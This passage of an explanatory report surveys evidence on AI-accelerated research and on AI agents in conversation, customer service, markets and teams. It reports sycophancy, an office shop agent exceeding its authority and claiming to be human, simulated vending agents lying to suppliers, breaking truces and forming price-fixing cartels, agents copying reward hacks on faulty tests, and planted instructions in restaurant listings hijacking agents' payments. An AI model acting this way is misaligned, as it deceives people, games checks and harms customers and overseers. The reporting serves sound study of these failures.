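Whose hours are counted matters much more. METR times newcomers to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates reflect the time its own researchers would need, this difference alone would reduce the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam acknowledges a difference of up to tenfold but replies that the gap is larger than that. However, OpenAI defines the time only as what "a human" would take, so it is unclear how much of the correction applies.

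The mix of tasks could explain much of the rest. METR mostly chose tasks that a program can score, while OpenAI's researchers delegate whatever comes up, including the inference code that agents get right a quarter of the time. Naam's data therefore show that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean an agent can work unsupervised for several hours in a company. They are weaker evidence that the benchmarks mismeasure the models' abilities.

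Naam's criticism of forecasts holds up better. In the original *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, AI can by now complete software tasks that take people months. Naam estimates that this is more than 100 times too high, so even after an 18-fold correction for newcomers' hours, it would still be more than five times too high. The AI Futures Project had warned that AI's performance on real tasks might lag well behind its performance on benchmark tasks.

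### Progress at Anthropic

Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also let METR examine its internal records for 11 weeks, and METR published the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5.

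METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's conclusion is more cautious than this interval. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. AP reported some disagreement within METR's team. The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the estimate was about 1.7 before the newest internal models were added, and that the results from public models alone could reflect a single jump with no lasting change in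 pace.

METR gives two reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace afterwards look fast. Naam likewise attributes much of the public acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its competitors. But some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated the models' effect in practice.

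It is harder to establish whether AI caused the acceleration than to show that the acceleration happened. METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models. It thinks AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. But according to Naam's summary of an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, and it remains unclear how much came from AI.

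These two explanations can both be partly right. A company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without training its final models on more compute, so METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out spending as a cause. The explanations also overlap, because some of the spending goes to running AI agents. If a company doubles its budget for agents and its researchers get more done, the gain can be credited partly to the spending and partly to the AI.

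Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its conclusions, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

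METR does not seem to have simply adopted Anthropic's view. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### How agents that often fail can still speed up research

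Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, not by working alone. OpenAI's success rates for unaided agents leave out most of that benefit. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October and the two reports counted success the same way, an unaided success rate of 35% would mean that researchers and agents together completed over 70% of these tasks.

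A researcher might give an agent a three-hour task and spend 20 minutes writing the request and checking the result. The agent succeeds alone 46% of the time. If a 30-minute correction is enough in half of the other cases, and the researcher has to do the whole task by hand in the rest, the task takes an average of about 77 minutes of the researcher's time instead of 180. The work is then more than twice as fast. If writing and checking take an hour, it is about 1.5 times as fast.

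The agent's running time hardly matters, because the researcher can do something else in the meantime. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at busy times. The average researcher's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, 11 times as much as in May. Some of this work replaces help from colleagues. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

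Faster work, however, doesn't translate fully into faster progress. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) calculated how much a researcher's total output would grow with eight times as much code of the same quality. In one standard economic model, where coding used to take half of a researcher's time, output grows with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code would mean about 2.8 times the output.

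Even a researcher who produces 2.8 times as much still has to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of processors. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated in April that making staff four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. If the relationship is a simple power law, progress grows roughly as the speed of labour to the power of 0.4:

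| Speed-up of labour | Speed-up of progress |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.75 times |
| 5 times | 1.9 times |
| 12 times | 2.7 times |

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. By this rule, a productivity gain of about 5 times would be enough to explain METR's figure of 1.9, so the acceleration could be real even if the employees overestimated their gains by a factor of two. Redwood Research's guess in April was much lower, about 1.55 times.

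OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff suggests a smaller effect there. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. If six people with agents do as much as ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, which by the same rule would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, the company's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. This matches the survey-based estimate surprisingly well, though the two periods overlap and a hypothetical trade is a crude way to measure productivity.

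## How does AI compare with people in one-to-one conversation?

A doctor taking a patient's history, a fundraiser or a tutor has to reply while the other person waits, and that person may take the conversation in a new direction. In text, AI systems now match or beat people at several tasks of this kind within a single conversation. They are weaker in live speech, and researchers know much less about whether people benefit from talking to an AI system repeatedly.

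### Passing as human

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for a person in conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran a version of this test in which an interrogator chatted by text with a person and a language model at the same time. After five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person.

According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators choosing between GPT-4.5 and a real person picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They picked Llama 3.1 in 56% of cases, which is not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%.

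The high scores depended on a prompt that told the model to play a character with a particular writing style. Without it, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and Llama to 38%. Bergen thinks the models can appear human but may not be able to work out for themselves how to do so.

Both models are now old, though the study only appeared in a journal in 2026. Bergen also thinks the test has come to measure humanlikeness more than intelligence. The models won by making the kind of mistakes people make, which would be of little use to most employers. The result is more relevant to fraud and to experiments in which researchers don't tell participants whom they are talking to.

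### Persuasion against professionals

Early persuasion experiments mostly compared AI with online crowd workers. One such experiment, run with GPT-4 by Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), suggested that AI could equal or surpass these workers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much stronger opponents. They included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

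Each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human debaters had picked the issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
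|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of crowd workers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (six models) | about 13 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Once the researchers allowed for chance, none of the 275 people in the first two studies was as persuasive as the average AI.

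Moving a slider costs nothing, so a further experiment used money. Canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

This is very close to the paid job of fundraising by text message. It is less like face-to-face fundraising, where rapport may matter more. People also find it easier to give away a pound they have just received than to make a monthly payment.

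*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi and two co-authors, 2026) tested a related task, selling, by having a chatbot steer shoppers towards sponsored books. About 61% of shoppers chose one, compared with the 20% expected if they had picked at random. The experiment had no human seller, so a good bookseller might have done as well.

### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

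The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

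This difference could well be smaller at work, because the platform didn't let anyone paste text or let the human persuaders type while they waited for a reply. A professional running a text campaign would have paragraphs ready to send.

The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had made things up. People who were persuaded may therefore simply have been misinformed. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

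Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This is a problem for evaluations of AI tutors that rely on asking pupils whether the lesson helped. Testing what pupils know a few weeks later would give much better evidence.

Most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

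### Taking a patient's history

In 2025, AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, conducted intake interviews with 100 real patients of a Boston clinic. Each patient described their complaint to it by text chat up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, while a physician watched and could step in. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* that the physicians never had to stop a conversation. The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints.

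Eight weeks later, a panel of doctors established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE had included it in a list of up to seven possibilities in 88 of 98 cases, and had ranked it first in 55. Reviewers who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinicians who saw the patients, but found the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective.

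AMIE and the clinicians worked under different conditions. The clinicians could examine the patients, and TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* mentions that in at least 44 cases they could also read AMIE's transcript first. No test confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, so a diagnosis often counted as correct because it agreed with a clinician's judgement. Most importantly, the study had no group of patients interviewed by a person instead of AMIE, so we don't know whether a nurse asking questions for the same length of time would have learned more or less.

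A larger study of a related task also had no human comparison group. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 American adults a chatbot to help them prepare for a medical visit. People who got an agent designed for the purpose were more likely to feel prepared than people who got a plain chatbot.

Studies comparing AI with doctors over live video have had mixed results. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (May 2026) found that primary care physicians equalled or outperformed a system called AI co-clinician in every area. The physicians scored 84% for their lists of possible diagnoses and the AI scored 73%, but with only 30 consultations per group, the difference could be due to chance. Some of the largest gaps were in perceived empathy, checking that patients had understood, and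 taking a thorough history, which is the core of an intake interview.

In August, Google announced better results for a video version of AMIE. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) describes a randomised comparison with physicians, in which actors played patients in 120 scenarios. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026) call the system's performance expert-level in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

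Using actors as patients makes the comparison fair, because every doctor and every system can face the same case. It also makes the test easier, because real patients may be anxious, have trouble with medical language or describe their symptoms in unexpected ways, as Brodeur and colleagues point out. According to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Google is running a larger randomised study with the health-care provider Included Health, which should be more informative.

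### Empathy in one exchange, therapy over months

AI often does well on empathy in text. Participants in the donation experiment rated it as more empathetic than the canvassers and enjoyed the conversation more, but they didn't know whether they were talking to a machine. In a 2025 study, Matan Rubin and colleagues gave people AI-written replies and told some that a person had written them. Those people found the replies more empathetic and supportive than people who thought a machine had written them. A counselling service that is open about using a chatbot should therefore expect lower ratings than a blind experiment suggests.

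A high rating for one exchange is also weak evidence that someone will get better. The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built for people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. In that 2025 trial of 210 adults, symptoms fell more over four weeks among users than among people on a waiting list.

That result is useful because the alternative for many patients is a waiting list, but it doesn't show that Therabot can do a therapist's job. A therapist may see someone for a year, notice that they have stopped mentioning their brother, and decide when to bring it up. To compare the two, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to a chatbot or a therapist and follow them for months.

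### When agreement passes for empathy

Therapists, doctors and tutors sometimes have to tell people they are wrong, but language models tend to agree too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that earlier researchers traced this fault to training on human preferences, because people favour agreeable answers.

In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues introduced the ELEPHANT benchmark, which tests whether a model will tell both sides of the same moral conflict that they did nothing wrong. For example, a husband and wife might separately describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. An adviser who reassures each of them has comforted them without judging the quarrel. The eleven models the researchers tested endorsed both sides in 48% of cases.

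Other parts of the benchmark use posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be at fault. An AI judge marks whether the model's reply validates the writer, avoids being direct or accepts the writer's framing of the problem. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), which describes this method, reports that scores also depend on whether researchers use a model's ordinary chat interface or its programming interface, so a published rate may not match what users see.

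These measures can also score politeness as sycophancy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) scored newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, alongside human comments. Rewriting the human comments to be more receptive to the other person's view, without changing their conclusions, raised their sycophancy scores. "I see why you were hurt, but you owe her an apology" would presumably score as more sycophantic than "You owe her an apology", although it is the better answer. Politeness is a less plausible explanation when a model endorses both sides of a quarrel.

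*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports studies in which 877 people rated conversations between users and chatbots. Sycophancy was consistently associated with perceived empathy. So when patients report that a chatbot understood them, it may only have agreed with them. An empathy rating alone can't distinguish the two, and training a model to raise that rating may make the model worse at the job.

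### Timing and tone in live speech

In a text chat, each side waits for the other to finish. In speech, people usually reply after about a fifth of a second, murmur "mm-hm" while the other person is still talking, and stay quiet when the other person is thinking.

*Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) compares the timing of eleven voice systems with that of people in recorded conversations. A score of 1 means a perfect match with human timing. People score 0.86, because no one responds exactly as the average person would. The best system, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, scores 0.47, and a system that never spoke would score 0.18. The best system's score is therefore a little over two fifths of the way from the score for silence to the score for people.

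Most of the systems' errors come from speaking too readily. People answer within a second after 78% of direct questions but only 7% of rhetorical ones. Even the more cautious systems answer that quickly 62–76% of the time, largely regardless of what the speaker meant. But when a speaker invites a quick "mm-hm", people start it before the speaker has finished 63% of the time, while only one system responds that early more than 6% of the time. The systems then typically talk for more than eight seconds, where a person would murmur for about one.

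In an intake interview, a patient who trails off while deciding whether to mention a symptom needs a few seconds of silence. An AI system would probably ask the next question instead, and the symptom could go unmentioned.

Older tests rewarded this eagerness. Full-Duplex-Bench, as *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes it, checks whether a system takes its turn when it should and how quickly. Under that kind of scoring, the open system Moshi ranked second because it answers in about a quarter of a second. It ranked tenth under the new scoring, which agrees much better with human judgements of the same conversations.

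Tone is a separate problem. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 people listened to short recorded conversations and judged whether one of the speakers was human. They judged nine voice systems from 2025 to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, and real people to be human 70% of the time in Chinese and 87% in English. The researchers had evened out the pauses, so slow replies can't explain the result. The systems were nearly as coherent as people, but they had a mechanical rhythm, stressed the wrong words and almost never hesitated.

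Callers may not mind if a voice sounds synthetic. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) played listeners the same customer-service lines spoken by an actor and by a synthetic voice. Listeners thought the synthetic voice sounded more human in only 19% of comparisons, but they would rather have talked to it in 36%. For the best-liked system, that preference rose to 49%, practically a tie with the actor.

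Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, collected 200 calls in which people booked or changed flights with one of four voice systems or a human agent. Human raters chose which of two calls had gone better, and AI judges tried to predict their choice. The best judge was right 65% of the time, no better than a rule that always picks the shorter call, while human raters agreed with each other 84% of the time. The judges were fairly small models, and larger ones may do better.

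## How well does AI work with customers, counterparts and teams?

Someone who phones an airline to change a flight cares more about whether the booking changes than about the agent's speaking rhythm. Customer service, bargaining, shopkeeping and teamwork all require more than conversation. The other side has its own aims and information, and a payment or a promise may be hard to undo. The parties often meet again, and a shopkeeper who gives in to one customer can expect others to hear about it.

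AI agents handle many exchanges with customers, counterparts and teams competently when the other party cooperates and the rules are clear. They do worse when people are vague, apply pressure or set a bad example.

### A disputed card payment

The best-known test of customer service is *τ-bench* (2024), from the software company Sierra. An AI agent talks to a customer played by a language model and can look up and change records in a company's database. The customer follows a written instruction that the agent can't see, while the agent must follow a written company policy. Each instruction allows only one correct outcome under the policy.

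A later version, which Sierra's *τ³-Bench* introduced, adds a simulated bank with 698 internal documents. If a customer disputes a card payment, the agent may have to do the following:

1. Find the right dispute policy, which may be spread over several documents.
2. Work out from the policy how to handle temporary credit.
3. Freeze the card.
4. Open the dispute.
5. Issue the temporary credit.

Some of the tools for these steps appear only in the documents, so the agent must find them there. At the end, a program checks whether the agent made the correct changes to the bank's database, so an agent that forgets the credit fails even if it explains everything politely.

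According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the older airline and retail tasks add a second condition, that the agent's messages must contain any information the customer asked for. An agent can meet both conditions and still break the policy, for example by processing a return before the customer confirms it.

When Sierra launched the banking test, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. Even when it was given exactly the documents it needed, it completed only 40%, so most of its failures came from misunderstanding or misapplying the rules. By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the best score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, 51.3%, with two other models less than a point behind. Neither organisation reports a score for trained bank staff, so it is unclear how 51.3% compares with human performance.

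Many support calls also require the customer to do something, such as change a phone setting. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) found that AI agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer through such steps than when they could do everything themselves.

Voice agents can also mishear callers. If an agent gets one letter of a confirmation code wrong, it can't verify the caller's identity and the rest of the call fails. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best voice system's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text agents.

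### Real customers are harder

Simulated customers make the agent's job easier. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

Simulated customers tend to open with a full name, email address, order number and date, while people are more likely to give a first name and say they need help with a return. About 29% of people's messages were very short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. People were also less polite and more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. These participants were playing a role, so customers with their own money at stake may be even harder to serve.

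Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had solved their problem. Participants said it had in 67% of the conversations that passed the database check and 71% of those that failed it, so the check barely predicted whether customers were satisfied. Other researchers have found errors in the benchmark, which may explain some of the disagreement. Customers can also be wrong, because they don't see the database and may be satisfied with the wrong refund.

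The best-known field evidence concerns older systems. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 support workers at a software company. Workers with an AI assistant that suggested replies resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. Replacing staff is a harder test than assisting them. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. A year later, its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people for customer service again.

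A company may keep human staff even when AI has the skills to do the work. An AI agent may recognise a case that deserves an exception but have no authority to grant one, and some customers want to deal with a person who is accountable for the decision.

### Taking the first offer

Service agents mostly apply rules that someone else has set. A buyer's agent has to find out what is on offer and choose. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents ordered meals from restaurants' agents. (A second version had customers hire contractors.) A customer might want a particular dish at a place with live music. The customer's agent searched, wrote to restaurants, received offers and paid for one. The customer's benefit from an order was

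U = V × F − P

where V is the value of the right meal to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that chose a restaurant without live music therefore wasted the whole price.

When the search returned three well-matched restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total benefit. But every model strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first. In a test of this bias, the models chose the first offer 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third.

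Suppose three restaurants offer the same meal for $10, $12 and $14, and their replies arrive in random order. An agent that compares all three offers pays $10, while one that always accepts the first offer pays $12 on average and gives the cheapest restaurant only a third of its orders. Restaurants would then gain more from replying faster than from cutting their prices.

With 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a small fraction of the restaurants on the longer list.

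Some restaurants also cheated by inventing awards or hiding instructions to the agent in their descriptions. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the cheating business, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some of these mistakes depend on the model. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between hotels, showing each set of options in two orders. Five weak models picked the first hotel 88–100% of the time, whatever it offered. Most of the others, including GPT-5.4, responded to price and quality. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026) still found a strong bias towards the first option among AI shopping agents.

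Neither study shows whether newer agents still accept the first offer, because the agents in both studies saw all the options at once. The stronger models in the Microsoft market already handled list order well, but they erred by accepting an offer without waiting for the other replies.

An agent that compares options carefully may still not choose what its user would. Given the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. If a user doesn't state a budget, the model's choice determines how much they spend.

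### Bargaining over real belongings

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic describes how Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

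Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Those are large differences given that the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

People hardly noticed which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Random choices would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. An employer would have the same difficulty judging an AI buyer, because a bad deal would look normal if the employer never saw the better one.

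Asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. The result might differ in a tougher market, because these agents were all versions of Claude and represented colleagues who had volunteered. No people haggled in either Anthropic's market or Microsoft's, so neither experiment shows whether AI bargains better or worse than a person.

### Knowing what someone else knows

One employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly, but almost nobody wants two of the same snowboard. It may not have known that he had one, and it wasn't allowed to ask him, as a friend shopping for him probably would have.

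Tests of reasoning about other minds also show that models are better at inferring what people know than at using this to predict what they will do. In a story from *SimpleToM* (Gu and colleagues, 2024), a shopper picks up a sealed can of mouldy crisps. Models nearly always answered correctly that she didn't know about the mould, but they did much worse at predicting that she would pay for the crisps.

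Those models are two years old, and the ones that reasoned at length before answering did better. But the result is still a good reason to test an agent's social understanding through its actions, because a negotiator who can describe the other side's beliefs gains little without using that knowledge to make the next offer.

### The shop that couldn't say no

A shopkeeper has to refuse some requests from regular customers. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes a 2025 test of this, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a mini-fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claude talked to office staff on Slack and asked a partner company, Andon Labs, to restock the shop.

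In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude ran a shop that lost money. Staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Claude was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but *Project Vend* concluded that Anthropic would not hire it to run a vending business.

Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claude could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. This raised prices and lengthened delivery estimates, but both became more realistic, and loss-making weeks became rare.

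Giving Claude an AI manager was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. On some nights the two agents also exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic points out that the manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

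Staff could still fool the shopkeeper. During a vote on a name for the AI manager, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a suggestion from a colleague named Mihir. After someone proposed changing this to "Big Mihir", Claude announced that Mihir was now chief executive. Another employee stopped the agents from agreeing to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, a type of contract that US law has banned since 1958.

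Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of these problems, because the agents made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. This resembles the sycophancy that chatbots show in conversation, but here it cost the shop money.

The shop depended on people partly for reasons unrelated to Claude's skill. People had to stock the shelves, and a person had to approve every purchase because Anthropic gave Claude no access to payments. A company might keep such a rule even for an excellent buyer, because someone has to be accountable for the money. But Claude showed poor judgement, as well as exceeding its authority, when it tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage.

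Anthropic did not test a human shopkeeper with the same customers. A new employee might also have fallen for a few of the tricks that colleagues spent months inventing, but probably would not have believed the one about the chief executive.

### The shop that kept the refunds

Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, simulates a similar business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and deals with hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The agent's score is the money it has at the end.

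Newer models do well on this measure, sometimes by acting unethically. In one test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on the same simulated street. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented rival quotes to get lower prices from suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors. Across six runs, it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds.

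Claude Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

The office shopkeeper was too generous, while the simulated ones were too ruthless. They ran on different models, so the setting can't explain the whole difference, but the scoring probably matters, because a final bank balance doesn't include the fines for price-fixing or the customers who would avoid the machine next year. A high score therefore shows that an agent can make money in the simulation, but an employer would still have to find out whether it could be trusted with real customers.

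### Two agents, half the success

In January 2026, *CooperBench* (2026) tested whether two AI agents could each add a feature to the same program when their changes might conflict. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 25% of the time, about half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. Since the single agent had the same programming ability, the difference must come mostly from coordination. The pairs rarely divided up the work or negotiated over who would change what, but they often succeeded when they did.

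Better organisation can make up for some of this weakness. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem also failed to work together at first, but dozens of them succeeded once they had a shared graph of what remained to be proved. In Anthropic's shop, a separate agent for custom clothing did better than the AI manager, and Anthropic partly credits the clear division of roles. These examples involve different models and tasks, so they don't show how newer agents would do on CooperBench.

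CooperBench compares two agents with one, so it doesn't show how either would compare with two programmers. Some evidence suggests that AI can help a human team. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, describe an earlier experiment in which two teams of Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise worked with a robot dog. The team with access to Claude got more done, and faster, than the team without it. With only two teams, the difference could partly be due to who was on them. Claude's role was to help, so the experiment also didn't test whether it could take responsibility for a share of the work.

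### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents that see each other's work can also pick up bad habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which might require the wrong answer for one input. An agent cheated if it broke the instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test. It could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

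When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A teammate's warning that the test was faulty reduced cheating considerably, to 20% of agents, if nobody had accepted the earlier cheat. If the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

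The same model behaved differently depending on what it saw, so a lack of programming skill doesn't explain the cheating. Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat acceptance as permission. When one sentence told agents that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, even though they were working alone and had no teammates' code to look at. Among agents in teams who saw neither that sentence nor any code, only 4 of 68 cheated. The record also showed agents a method that worked, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats.

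Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32%. A company could therefore reduce the spread of cheating by starting new agents for new tasks.

The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, though its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. Most of the other experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the 94% isn't a rate for AI agents in general.

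Vaid notes that people also break rules more readily after seeing others do it. But the study included no human programmers, so it doesn't show whether a team of agents would cheat more often than a team of people under the same pressure to pass the tests.

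## How much of the economy do these tests leave out?

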